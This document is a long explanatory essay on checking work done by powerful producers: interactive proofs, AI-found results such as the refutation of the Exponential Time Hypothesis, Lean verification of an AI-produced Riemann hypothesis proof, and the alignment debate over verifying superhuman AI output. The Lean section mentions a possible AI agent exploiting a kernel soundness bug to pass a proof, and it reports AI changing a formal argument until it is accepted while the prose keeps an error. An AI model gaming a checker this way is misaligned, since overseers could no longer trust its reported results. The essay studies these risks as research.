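Now suppose the producer claims that the sum is 18. It can't send 5X + 6, because the values at 0 and 1 add up to 17, so it has to send something else, such as 6X + 6, which passes the first test because 6 and 12 add up to 18. But at 10 this equals 66, while the true value is 56, so the producer has to justify the false value 66. It sends 20Y + 23, which also passes because 23 and 43 add up to 66. At 7 this equals 163, which is 66 modulo 97. The checker calculates g(10, 7), gets 93 instead of 66 and rejects the claim.

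The lines 6X + 6 and 5X + 6 meet at 0, so if the checker had picked 0, the producer could have answered honestly from then on without being caught. Two different straight lines meet at one point at most, even modulo a prime. So whatever false line the producer sends, the checker has at most 1 chance in 97 of picking a point where it meets the true line. If the checker picks any other point, the producer must send a false line in the second round too, where the chance of escaping detection is again at most 1 in 97. A false sum therefore passes with probability at most 2/97, or about 2 per cent.

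That figure assumes the producer can't predict the random numbers. If it knew in advance that the checker would pick 10, it could send 56X + 78. At 0 and 1 this gives 78 and 37, which add up to 18 modulo 97, and at 10 it gives 56, the true value. The producer would then pass every later test, and the checker would accept a wrong sum.

With two variables, adding up the values is easier than using the protocol. With a hundred, there are about 10³⁰ values to add, but the protocol takes only a hundred rounds and the checker still calculates g only once. A larger prime keeps the chance of error small.

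The method also works on puzzles like 3-SAT. If 1 stands for "on" and 0 for "off", rule 1 in the puzzle above becomes 1 − (1 − A)(1 − B)(1 − C), which equals 0 when all three switches are off and 1 otherwise. Multiplying the expressions for all the rules gives a polynomial that equals 1 for each solution and 0 for every other setting, so its sum over all the settings is the number of solutions. A producer can then prove that a puzzle has no solution by proving that the sum is 0, as long as the prime is larger than the number of settings. These polynomials curve, and two different curves can meet at several points, so the error bound rises in proportion to the highest power of any variable. For a hundred switches, each appearing in at most twenty rules, and the prime 2¹⁰⁷ − 1, the chance of accepting a false sum is still below one in a trillion trillion. A checker who can ask questions can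 therefore become almost certain that a large puzzle has no solution, even though nobody knows a short written certificate for this.

### How far questioning can go

Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published this method in 1990, and Adi Shamir extended it the same year to every problem in the class PSPACE. A problem is in PSPACE if a computer can solve it with memory that grows polynomially with the length of the input, however long it takes. A computer with that much memory can also work out the producer's best strategy in any interactive proof, so every problem that has an interactive proof is in PSPACE. Together, these results show that IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs.

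PSPACE includes all of NP, the corresponding "no" answers and many questions about games. For example, whether one player can force a win from a given position on a large Hex board depends on every reply the opponent could make, every answer to each reply and so on. No one could read through all of these sequences, but a checker with an ordinary computer could become nearly certain that a claimed win is real by questioning a producer for a manageable number of rounds. A commenter on Wentworth's post suggested that checking whether a series of actions is the first half of a plan to take over the world may be a problem of this type.

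The theorem assumes that the producer can work out the true answers to the checker's questions. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *Open No More*, note that IP = PSPACE covers every problem that a quantum computer can solve quickly, since those problems are all in PSPACE. An ordinary computer can therefore check them by interactive proof, without any assumption about Learning with Errors. But the producer in that proof would need to do calculations that seem far beyond a quantum computer. Mahadev's protocol needs the assumption because its producer is only a quantum computer.

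The proof of IP = PSPACE also requires the calculation to be open to inspection, so that someone can turn it into a polynomial. The same post describes a 2026 paper in which Adam Bouland and colleagues constructed an oracle, an imaginary black box that answers questions without revealing how. A quantum computer that can consult this oracle can quickly solve a problem that has no interactive proof. Real questions often involve something like a black box, such as a laboratory measurement or a person's opinion, and IP = PSPACE does not guarantee that questioning will work there.

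### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

These results hold whether the producer found the certificate easily or with difficulty. But one reason to think that powerful producers and weak checkers can be useful to each other is the belief that finding an answer is far harder than checking it, and part of that belief turned out to be wrong in October 2026.

Checking a proposed solution to a 3-SAT puzzle takes one pass through the rules, while trying every setting of n switches takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. Researchers have found faster ways to search, and the record in August 2026 was about 1.307ⁿ steps, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in an online list of open problems. At that rate, each extra switch adds about 31 per cent to the work. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured a limit to such improvements, known as the Exponential Time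 Hypothesis (ETH). Under ETH, there is a constant c greater than 0 such that every method takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps on the hardest puzzles.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the hypothesis. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, give the running time of OpenAI's algorithm, apart from a polynomial factor, as

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

where O stands for some fixed multiple. Dividing the exponent by n leaves a quantity that shrinks towards 0 as n grows, so for large enough puzzles the algorithm beats 2ᶜⁿ whatever c is. The algorithm also counts the solutions, and it works for rules that name any fixed number of switches, which refutes a stronger version of the hypothesis as well.

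By the next day Anthropic had posted its own refutation, *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026). According to the paper, an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input, and Anthropic researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. Both companies supplied proofs in Lean, a program that checks every step.

People still wanted a proof they could follow. According to 许, Impagliazzo told a Chinese science newspaper that the first version OpenAI sent him was completely unreadable, so he, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT helped produce a clearer one before publication. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, working separately, soon posted simpler proofs, and Fortnow recommends O'Donnell's to anyone who wants to understand the result.

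The algorithm has no practical use. The quantity in the exponent shrinks so slowly that, even if the fixed multiple were 1, it would fall to a half only when n reached 2²⁵⁶, which is not far below the number of atoms in the observable universe. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates from OpenAI's parameters that the algorithm tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches and rules, which is more than any computer could store. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026), Fortnow predicts that no version will beat conflict-driven clause learning, the method engineers' programs now use to solve satisfiability problems.

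The refutation does show, though, that decades of failure by human researchers were weak evidence that no better algorithm existed. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) includes notes William Gasarch wrote two years earlier on why people believed various conjectures. He had two main reasons for believing that P and NP differ. Many people had tried and failed to solve NP problems quickly, and a quick method for satisfiability would give a quick method for every problem in NP, which seemed too good to be true. For ETH he had only the first reason and his own opinion.

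Two similar conjectures were disproved in the same month. One concerned 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Anyone can check three proposed numbers with two additions, but the standard way of finding them takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers. Anthropic's AI lowered the exponent to 1.9992, though many theorists had thought it could not go below 2.

Estimates of how much harder finding is than checking now depend on which conjecture replaces ETH. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm for 3-SAT runs in 2 to the power n⁰·⁹⁹ steps, or with n raised to any other fixed power below 1. The new algorithms do not come close to that speed. Brunner and colleagues show that most of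 the conclusions researchers drew from ETH still hold under the hypothesis, with slightly smaller exponents. If the hypothesis is true, finding is still astronomically harder than checking for large puzzles. But it is also unproved, and the evidence for it is mostly of the kind that turned out to be misleading for ETH.

### Why P versus NP is still open

A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would show that P equals NP, but the new algorithm is far slower than that. It also does little to speed up other problems in NP. Fortnow points out that the best methods for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through n cities, still take about 2ⁿ steps. Translating that problem into 3-SAT requires so many variables that the gain disappears. Bernardo Subercaseaux noticed a small general improvement. If a standard theoretical computer can check a certificate in T steps,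 another can find out in 2ᵏ steps whether one exists, where k grows slightly more slowly than T.

No one has proved that P and NP differ, either. In June 2026 Fortnow wrote in *Respect the P v NP Problem* that the field had no viable approach, and in October he said that none of the hundreds of results OpenAI had just released brought an answer closer. In November AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI proved that VP and VNP differ. These classes are the counterparts of P and NP for calculations that use only addition and multiplication, and theorists had long treated the question as an easier problem to solve before P versus NP. Aaronson (2026) says in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the refutation of ETH had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 per cent, and that the new proof raised it to 96.

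Basu and Sabin (2026) warned on 28 November, in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, that bank transactions and nuclear secrets would be at risk if AI solved the P versus NP problem. A proof that P differs from NP would not break encryption, but a practical algorithm showing that they are equal would break most of it. Fortnow notes that such an algorithm would also let a computer find any mathematical proof of reasonable length. For precisely stated questions, finding an answer would then be little harder than checking it.

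### What the theorems assume

Everything above requires a precise specification. In the sum-check protocol, the two sides agree on g before they start, and the checker can calculate its value at any point. Nobody has such a formula for whether a piece of medical advice is good or a research plan is wise. Someone could specify a substitute, such as whether the advice follows a list of published guidelines, and an interactive proof could then establish with near certainty that the advice follows them. The advice could still be bad if the guidelines were wrong.

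Even a precise specification can miss what people want to know. Patterson's two crystals, for example, give the same X-ray intensities, so a proposed structure can match the intensities and still be wrong. Mathematicians run a similar risk when a computer checks a proof, because the statement it checks may differ from the one they intended. Szeider therefore read the Lean statement of OpenAI's result and found that it matched the intended one, except for a slightly weaker bound.

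The theorems also describe how the amount of work grows and what happens with the hardest inputs, so they settle little about any one question. Programs based on conflict-driven clause learning solve many satisfiability problems with huge numbers of variables, because problems from engineering are seldom the hardest possible. Conversely, a check that takes polynomial time may still take too long for a person. If the work grows with the cube of a document's length, a document twice as long takes eight times as much work to check.

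Finally, the producer must be able to supply the certificate or answer the questions. A program trained on examples may give a correct answer without having anything like a proof of it. AlphaFold provides a structure and a confidence score, but no argument that a checker could follow from the amino acid sequence to the fold. Some researchers want AI systems to debate each other before a human judge. They borrow the idea of a weak checker and strong producers from interactive proofs, but the judge has no formula like g.

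## Computer-checked proofs that no one can read

Mathematicians can often state a claim so precisely that a computer can check a proof of it, even if no person can follow the proof. Until recently, other mathematicians did nearly all the checking, and they sometimes missed mistakes for years.

### Proofs that strained their referees

In 1879 Alfred Kempe, a London barrister, published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. He imagined the smallest map that needed five. Every map has a country with at most five neighbours, so he set one such country aside. The rest of the map, being smaller, needs only four colours. If the neighbours use all four, Kempe freed one for the remaining country by swapping two colours along a chain of adjoining countries. With five neighbours he sometimes needed two swaps. Either swap works alone, but the first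 can alter the chain that the second depends on. Percy Heawood pointed this out in 1890, with a map of 25 countries on which the method fails. He also used part of Kempe's argument to prove that five colours are always enough.

Andrew Wiles's referees did better. In June 1993 he announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. One referee, Nicholas Katz, spent that summer checking his share of the 200-page manuscript line by line and emailing Wiles questions. Wiles answered most of them quickly, but one exposed a gap in an estimate that the whole proof needed. It took Wiles and his former student Richard Taylor until September 1994 to work around it.

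By then mathematicians already had a proof that nobody could read in full. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved the four-colour theorem by extending Kempe's approach. They listed more than 1,800 arrangements of countries and showed that every map contains at least one of them. A computer then took more than a thousand hours to show that none could occur in the smallest map needing five colours.

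The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that accepting Appel and Haken's argument changed what counted as a proof. Mathematicians had always been able to survey a proof step by step, and nobody had surveyed this one. People who believed the theorem were trusting that a computer had worked properly, much as a physicist trusts a detector. Other philosophers replied that surveying is only how people find out whether an argument is a proof. Tymoczko's comparison is fair, since computers and programs do fail, but human readers also miss errors. In 1981 a student, Ulrich Schmidt, went through part of Appel and Haken's work for a thesis and found a significant error in the part they had checked by hand, and they repaired it.

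Thomas Hales gave his referees an even harder job with the proof of Kepler's conjecture that he and his student Samuel Ferguson completed in 1998. Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a grocer's stack of oranges, which fills about 74 per cent of space. The proof combined some 300 pages of text with gigabytes of programs and data. Twelve referees worked on it for years, then reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct but could not certify all the calculations. Hales decided to have a computer check every logical step, in the text as well as the calculations, and his team finished in 2014. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) puts the effort at about 20 work-years and the length of the computer-checked proof at about 500,000 lines.

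### How a proof assistant works

Hales's team used proof assistants, programs in which people write statements and proofs in a formal language so that a computer can check every step. The most popular one among mathematicians is now Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced at Microsoft in 2013. An example on the Lean website defines a prime as a whole number greater than 1 with no divisor between 1 and itself, then states the theorem that every whole number greater than 1 has a prime factor. The proof has two cases. If the number is prime, it is its own prime factor. If it isn't, it has a smaller divisor greater than 1, and any prime factor of that divisor is also a factor of the original number.

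A person writing a proof in Lean does not write out every logical step. Commands called tactics search for the small steps and assemble them into a complete formal proof. The kernel, a small program at the centre of Lean, then checks whether each step is valid. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* gives the example of 1 + 1 = 2, which the kernel checks by computing both sides and confirming that they are the same. The formal proof serves as a certificate that the kernel checks regardless of how it was produced, so a badly written tactic or an AI system choosing the steps does not put the result at risk.

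Most proofs also draw on a library. Lean's main library, Mathlib, has more than 700 contributors and holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, any of which a new proof can cite. These all depend on a few axioms, which users accept without proof. An author can leave a gap in a proof by writing "sorry" in place of a missing step. Lean treats this as an extra axiom, so listing the axioms a theorem depends on shows whether it relies on such a gap.

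The kernel does not check whether a definition is the right one. Suppose the example's definition of a prime had left out "greater than 1". Then 1 would count as prime, because no numbers lie between 1 and 1 to divide it. Since 1 divides every whole number, the theorem about prime factors would be trivially true, and the kernel would accept a very short proof of it. According to Lean's manual, the program can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement someone intended.

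Until recently, people had to turn written proofs into formal ones by hand. In 2026, AI systems took over much of this work. Anthropic's system formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, according to Hales, and produced 13 million lines of Lean.

### Buzzard's four questions

Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, runs a blog about Lean called Xena. In November 2026 he set out four questions to ask about a Lean proof, especially one written by AI, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

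1. Does the statement in Lean match the statement in ordinary mathematics?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid?

To show how the first can go wrong, Buzzard wrote a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which a, b, c and n are any natural numbers with n at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 and n = 3 is a counterexample. The code still compiles because it only states the claim and doesn't prove it. But anyone who tried to prove it would fail, and would probably notice why. The faulty definition of a prime is more dangerous because it makes a theorem easier to prove. Readers of a formal statement therefore need to look hardest for ways it may be weaker than the one they wanted.

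Any mathematician who knows Lean could spot the mistake in Buzzard's example, but other statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the building blocks of all finite groups, using about 5,600 lines of essential definitions from a library that AI wrote. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. This is good evidence that the definitions don't leave out a group that belongs on the list, because the theorem would then be false and the proof would fail. But definitions that let in groups that don't belong would only make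 the theorem weaker, and the proof could still succeed.

Sometimes the Lean code does not contain a paper's main theorem. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by its AI, and it has since retracted three because of a sign error. None of those three came with Lean code. Of the 290 results that did, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered more. A reader who took the presence of Lean code as a guarantee would be relying on a check that nobody had made. Buzzard wrote that people had yet to work through his questions for many of the other papers.

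Compiling the code can also be difficult. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the code in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of his computer, in case it deleted his files. His computer soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic he could not vouch for the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

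The third question matters because Lean files can change notation and run programs as they compile, so a line that looks like the right theorem may mean something else. For proofs that might be malicious, the Lean manual recommends a tool called comparator. The person who wants the proof first writes the theorem statement in a separate file on a computer they trust. They also list the axioms they will allow, according to the tool's page on Reservoir, Lean's package catalogue. Comparator compiles the submitted proof in a sandbox and exports it as plain data. It then runs the kernel on the exported proof outside the sandbox, where the submitted code can no longer interfere, and checks that the theorem matches the one in the trusted file.

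### Bugs in the kernel

Buzzard's last question depends on the kernel. A soundness bug is a mistake that lets the kernel accept a proof of something false. Accepting one such proof can make anything provable, because every statement follows from a contradiction.

Lean's developers had found very few soundness bugs until 2026, when AI models became good at finding them. De Moura published two reports on such bugs that August. In *Riemann con leche*, Joachim Breitner (2026), who works on Lean, recalls the worry that an AI agent asked for a hard proof might look for a bug to exploit instead. He has not seen an agent try this unless someone told it to.

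Lean users had long rechecked proofs with kernels that other people had written. This guards against programming mistakes, which different authors are unlikely to share, but not against contradictions in the rules of Lean's logic, because every kernel applies the same rules. The repeated sightings of mesosomes in bacteria had the same weakness, since the laboratories all used the same chemicals.

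Breitner therefore wanted a kernel with a proof of its own reliability. He supervised Anthropic's Claude models as they wrote one, called con-leche. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the proof gives everything con-leche accepts an interpretation in terms of sets. If con-leche ever accepted a contradiction, set theory would contain one too, and most mathematicians already rely on set theory.

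Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. This is somewhat circular, because a bug in the kernel could have let through a bad proof. But a false acceptance would require both a kernel bug that affected the proof about con-leche and a fault in con-leche that affected the theorem being checked, and two such errors are much less likely than one.

A compiler could still introduce an error when it turns con-leche into instructions for a computer. To guard against this, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a second kernel, con-ron, in the programming language Rust, and then used a separate tool to prove that con-ron follows the same checking algorithm. A proof that passes both kernels has been checked by programs built with two different compilers, which are unlikely to have the same bug.

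### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

These kernels had their largest test when they were a few weeks old. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It takes a complex number, which has a real and an imaginary part, and gives another complex number. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have a real part of ½.

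On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes the release as a four-page note and 175,187 Lean files with about 17 million lines and no comments. Alpöge and Claude had also drafted a prose version, but it ran past 250,000 pages and he chose not to publish it. He wrote in the note that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

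The checkers could settle Buzzard's first question quickly because Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had reported the statement more than a year earlier, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. It is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is ½. Like the makers of the star chart that Galle used to find Neptune, the people who wrote it did not have the later result in mind.

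Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* recounts how the number 1 became one of the exceptions. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it a value of about −0.977 there. David Loeffler's first version did not exclude 1, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the danger. If the assigned value had been 0, the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. The value isn't 0, so the exception makes no difference.

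Andrew Sutherland of MIT began running checks on the day of the release. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that every file compiled and that the theorem depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. The copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte, so nobody had tampered with the definitions. Lean users also made a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Comparator and a similar tool built into con-leche confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the same statement.

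The exported proof takes up 62 gigabytes and cannot run any code. Several kernels checked either this export or the compiled files:

| Kernel | How it differs from the others | Result |
|---|---|---|
| leanchecker | Lean's official kernel, run on its own | Accepted all 175,187 files |
| nanoda | Separately written, in Rust | Accepted the export in 28 minutes |
| lean4lean | Follows the official kernel closely | Accepted all the files, five of them after Sutherland raised a time limit |
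| con-leche | Has a proof of its own consistency | Accepted the export in just over 3 minutes |
| con-ron | Rust translation of con-leche | Accepted the export |

The versions of con-leche and con-ron supplied with Lean gave no verdict because they did not support one construction in the proof. Newer versions supported it. Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the check from Alpöge's published files and got the same verdict from Lean's kernel and nanoda. By the next day, dozens of people had compiled the code and produced identical exports.

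Lean's users and developers certified both the statement and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 21 November (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). According to Maier, some slower runs repeating these checks were still going the next morning. Mathematicians usually need months to check a major proof (Yates, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, 2026).

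Claude helped find the proof and wrote con-leche, and both Sutherland and Rubinstein used Anthropic's Claude Code to run their checks. It would be hard to call the checks independent if all the evidence had come through Claude, but nanoda and lean4lean have other authors and are older than con-leche. Anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can also download the exported proof and run comparator on it without any AI.

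### What people still had to judge

Instead of 17 million lines, somebody had to read only about twenty, which contain the statements of the theorems and the list of axioms. Artificial Wasteland goes through them clause by clause. Each exception in the statement of the Riemann hypothesis excludes some zeros, so a reader has to check that it doesn't exclude too many. For example, if a clause had limited the theorem to zeros with an imaginary part below three trillion, the theorem would only have restated a result that mathematicians had already obtained by computation, and the kernels would still have accepted the proof.

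Alpöge's release also contained four further theorems. Three of them concern Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Mathlib had no ready-made statement of these theorems, so people had to read Alpöge's own. Two of them cover only zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. They would be false if they included 0, because some of these functions have zeros with real part 0. People also had to judge how much the results covered, because mathematicians often use the name "generalised Riemann hypothesis" for a claim about a much wider family of functions, which Alpöge did not prove.

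Anyone who accepts the twenty lines also accepts the Mathlib definitions they rely on. Experts have reviewed these definitions, and Mathlib contains proofs that its zeta function has the properties it should, such as being zero at the negative even numbers. A serious mistake in the definition would probably have broken some of those proofs. People also have to accept the three axioms and the consistency of set theory, and believe that the kernels, which different people wrote in different languages, do not all share a fault. Anyone who has not run the kernels must rely on reports from those who have.

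When a proof also has a written version, Lean may have checked a different argument from the written one. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down, along with a Lean version that its AI had produced. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. An AI that must produce code Lean accepts can change the argument until it works, while the written version may keep a wrong step. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no general procedure can resolve the ambiguities of mathematical prose, and show that this task is harder than deciding whether programs halt.

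This matters a great deal to someone who wants to learn the method from the paper or reuse one of its intermediate steps, since the kernel may never have checked that step. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true has little reason to worry, as long as the formal statement is right.

### Certainty and understanding

Alpöge's proof left mathematicians certain of a theorem that nobody could explain from beginning to end. The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede regard this as a failure. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that a proof should be intelligible, so that mathematicians can share it and learn from it. They think proof has a special place in mathematics because it lets people check a claim for themselves.

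Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, makes a similar complaint in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes theorems that Lean has verified, but considers this basically an appeal to authority. He does not count himself as knowing OpenAI's results until he has studied them and convinced himself. He also objects to people calling the problems solved on the day OpenAI released the papers, before mathematicians had a chance to examine them.

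Hales says he values mathematics for its consistency and its reliability as a support for science. Kempe's proof illustrates why reliability matters so much. It was short and easy to follow, and for eleven years its readers thought they understood why four colours were enough, yet they missed the error. Readers of ordinary proofs also depend on other people more than the ideal suggests, because a long proof cites results that few of them have checked. De Toffoli and Duede accept this, and also that published proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes.

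The Lean proof therefore gives better grounds for believing the Riemann hypothesis than a few referees reading a paper could. It also settles hundreds of theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then ...", which require only that the hypothesis be true. But De Toffoli and Duede are right that knowing only that a result is true gives mathematicians little to work with. Even Kempe's failed argument was useful to people who understood it, because its chains of countries eventually led to Appel and Haken's proof.

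Mathematicians immediately began explaining Alpöge's proof, as others had with the unreadable first version of OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, an illustrated guide, divides the argument into one hard estimate and two familiar steps. The estimate puts an upper limit on certain sums over prime numbers. Standard methods then show that a zero with a real part above ½ would break this limit, and a symmetry of the zeta function rules out the corresponding zeros below ½.

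The hard estimate remains the difficulty. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, a 265-page working guide written with the help of several AI systems, deduces the hypothesis from a central inequality. It reduces that inequality to thirteen further assumptions, for which it relies on the Lean files instead of giving proofs. On 25 November Luke Sernau of Anthropic released a Lean version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Sutherland checked it, and it may be short enough for specialists to study. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians went to hear Thorne speak about the proof in Cambridge on 1 December.

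They had made much faster progress with an earlier result, the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis in OpenAI's October papers. This hypothesis is a weaker claim that all the zeros stay at least some fixed distance from the line where the real part is 1. Number theorists had unpacked the argument within two weeks, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", whereas mathematicians had expected it to need new concepts. It drew partly on techniques that he and Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University had pioneered, so some of the people checking it already knew its parts.

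Radziwiłł thinks most of the consequences of the Riemann hypothesis follow from this weaker result. Because he and his colleagues can follow the argument, they can look for other problems where the same combination of ideas might work. If they had found a mistake in it, they could have tried to save part of the result, as Heawood did with Kempe's.

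## The dispute over whether research is easier to check than to do

Mathematicians quickly agreed on what Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis had to show, because Mathlib already contained the statement. Most research has no formal statement to check a result against. A biologist proposing a mechanism or an engineer proposing a design offers reasons and some evidence, and other people decide whether these are good enough.

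Since 2022, AI safety researchers have argued about how well people could verify results produced by an AI system more capable than they are. The dispute is mainly about alignment research, which is work on getting AI systems to do what people intend. If people can recognise good alignment research that they couldn't have done themselves, they can hand much of the work over to AI.

### Yudkowsky's argument

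Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, made the pessimistic case in 2022, in a long list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. Several items on the list combine into an argument about checking:

1. A powerful AI searches through options that people would not think of, so people can't go through all the possibilities themselves.
2. Its outputs have their effects through the real world, which people only partly understand.
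3. If a plan achieves something that people can't already do, it must rely on facts that the AI has worked out and they have not.
4. People therefore can't use their own knowledge to work out everything the plan would do.

Yudkowsky concludes that a human check is not enough to make it safe to use any AI output powerful enough to stop everyone else from building an AI that kills people on a vast scale. His example of a way to stop them is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips companies use to train AI. He does not recommend this, and chose it to indicate roughly how much power the task would take.

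He compares the checkers to people in the thirteenth century who see the design of an air conditioner. They could study every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physics they don't know. They could switch one on and feel the air, but they would not learn from that whether it does harm somewhere else or much later. Manufacturers used refrigerants that damage the ozone layer for more than forty years before chemists raised the alarm in 1974.

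Yudkowsky objects to testing by trial because people may not survive the first failure of a sufficiently dangerous system. He does not claim that they would fail given a century and unlimited attempts.

Medicine and ecology support his second premise, since treatments and introduced species often have effects that nobody predicted. Mathematics counts against applying the argument to every powerful output. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis relied on ideas that had been missed for decades, but people could accept it without predicting anything about the world. Biologists also confirmed the double helix without foreseeing genetic engineering. People can check a finding without knowing everything that will follow from it, but they need to know at least the important consequences of a plan before approving it. Alignment research involves both, because a company that accepts a finding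 about how to make AI safe may then build something based on it.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human ratings, thought Yudkowsky's claim was probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He said that in his experience, checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field of research, and he gave several examples when a reader asked for them.

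In physics, it is far easier to verify that general relativity or quantum mechanics explains the known phenomena than to invent either theory. It is also easier to check which conclusions the Large Hadron Collider's results support than to design and build the collider. In theoretical computer science, a mediocre researcher can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one. In machine learning, a checker usually needs more than the paper, such as the code or an independent replication. A customer can judge software by using it and by asking the programmers to explain their work and write good tests. Anyone who can run experiments on a new graphics chip or quantum computer can assess it more easily than they could build one.

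Physics supports his view well. Einstein worked for years on general relativity, but a physicist with the finished theory can calculate in a few pages how Mercury's orbit should shift and compare the answer with observation. His quantum computer example needs a qualification, because some outputs can be checked only with another quantum computer or a protocol like Mahadev's. Most of his examples also assume a cooperative producer who explains the work, supplies the code and writes tests. Checking is harder when the producer is trying to mislead the checker.

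Christiano extends the claim to philosophy, forecasting and alignment, where he thinks evaluating a paper is still meaningfully easier than writing it, particularly if the paper has to include a convincing justification. He acknowledges that others have different intuitions about these fields and that he does not know how to resolve the disagreement.

One person responded by citing Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem. Reading the proof was certainly easier than writing it, but its readers missed the flaw. Another agreed that checking is much easier than producing, but doubted that it is generally easy enough. If checking always took a hundredth of the effort of producing, a plan that would take people ten thousand years to devise would still take them a century to check.

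### Knowing which questions to ask

John Wentworth also made a more practical objection to Christiano. He argued that the hard part in most fields is working out which questions to ask and what to pay attention to, and that people who lack this expertise can't reliably recognise it in others. Someone objected that even a person who knows nothing about hacking can see whether a hack works. Wentworth replied that a good hacker also cares whether other people can understand and modify the code, which an outsider would not think to ask about.

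He returned to the subject in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (Wentworth, 2024). In the discussion below it, he imagines paying a contractor to write part of an app he is building. The contractor sends back a lot of code, and he wants to know whether it does what he wants and whether it has any security holes. Some tools can prove such things about a program, but he would first have to state what he wants in a formal language. He expects this to take at least as much work as writing the code, if he understands what he wants well enough to do it at all. Even then, a security expert would be suspicious of the assumptions behind the proof.

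In another of his examples, a hundred workers each make one part of an expensive product. Every part has to work, and nobody can afford to test the whole product repeatedly. The product fails at launch. The worker who made one of the connectors has no idea whether that connector was at fault, and finding out would be a large project in itself.

Wentworth thinks the same problem affects ordinary shopping. Someone who buys a desk and chair may get a sore neck months later without connecting it to the height of the screen. Because customers don't notice such faults when they choose, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He also mentions a long argument with Christiano about single-hose portable air conditioners. These blow indoor air out through the hose, which draws warm outside air into the building, but a buyer standing in front of the machine feels only the cold air.

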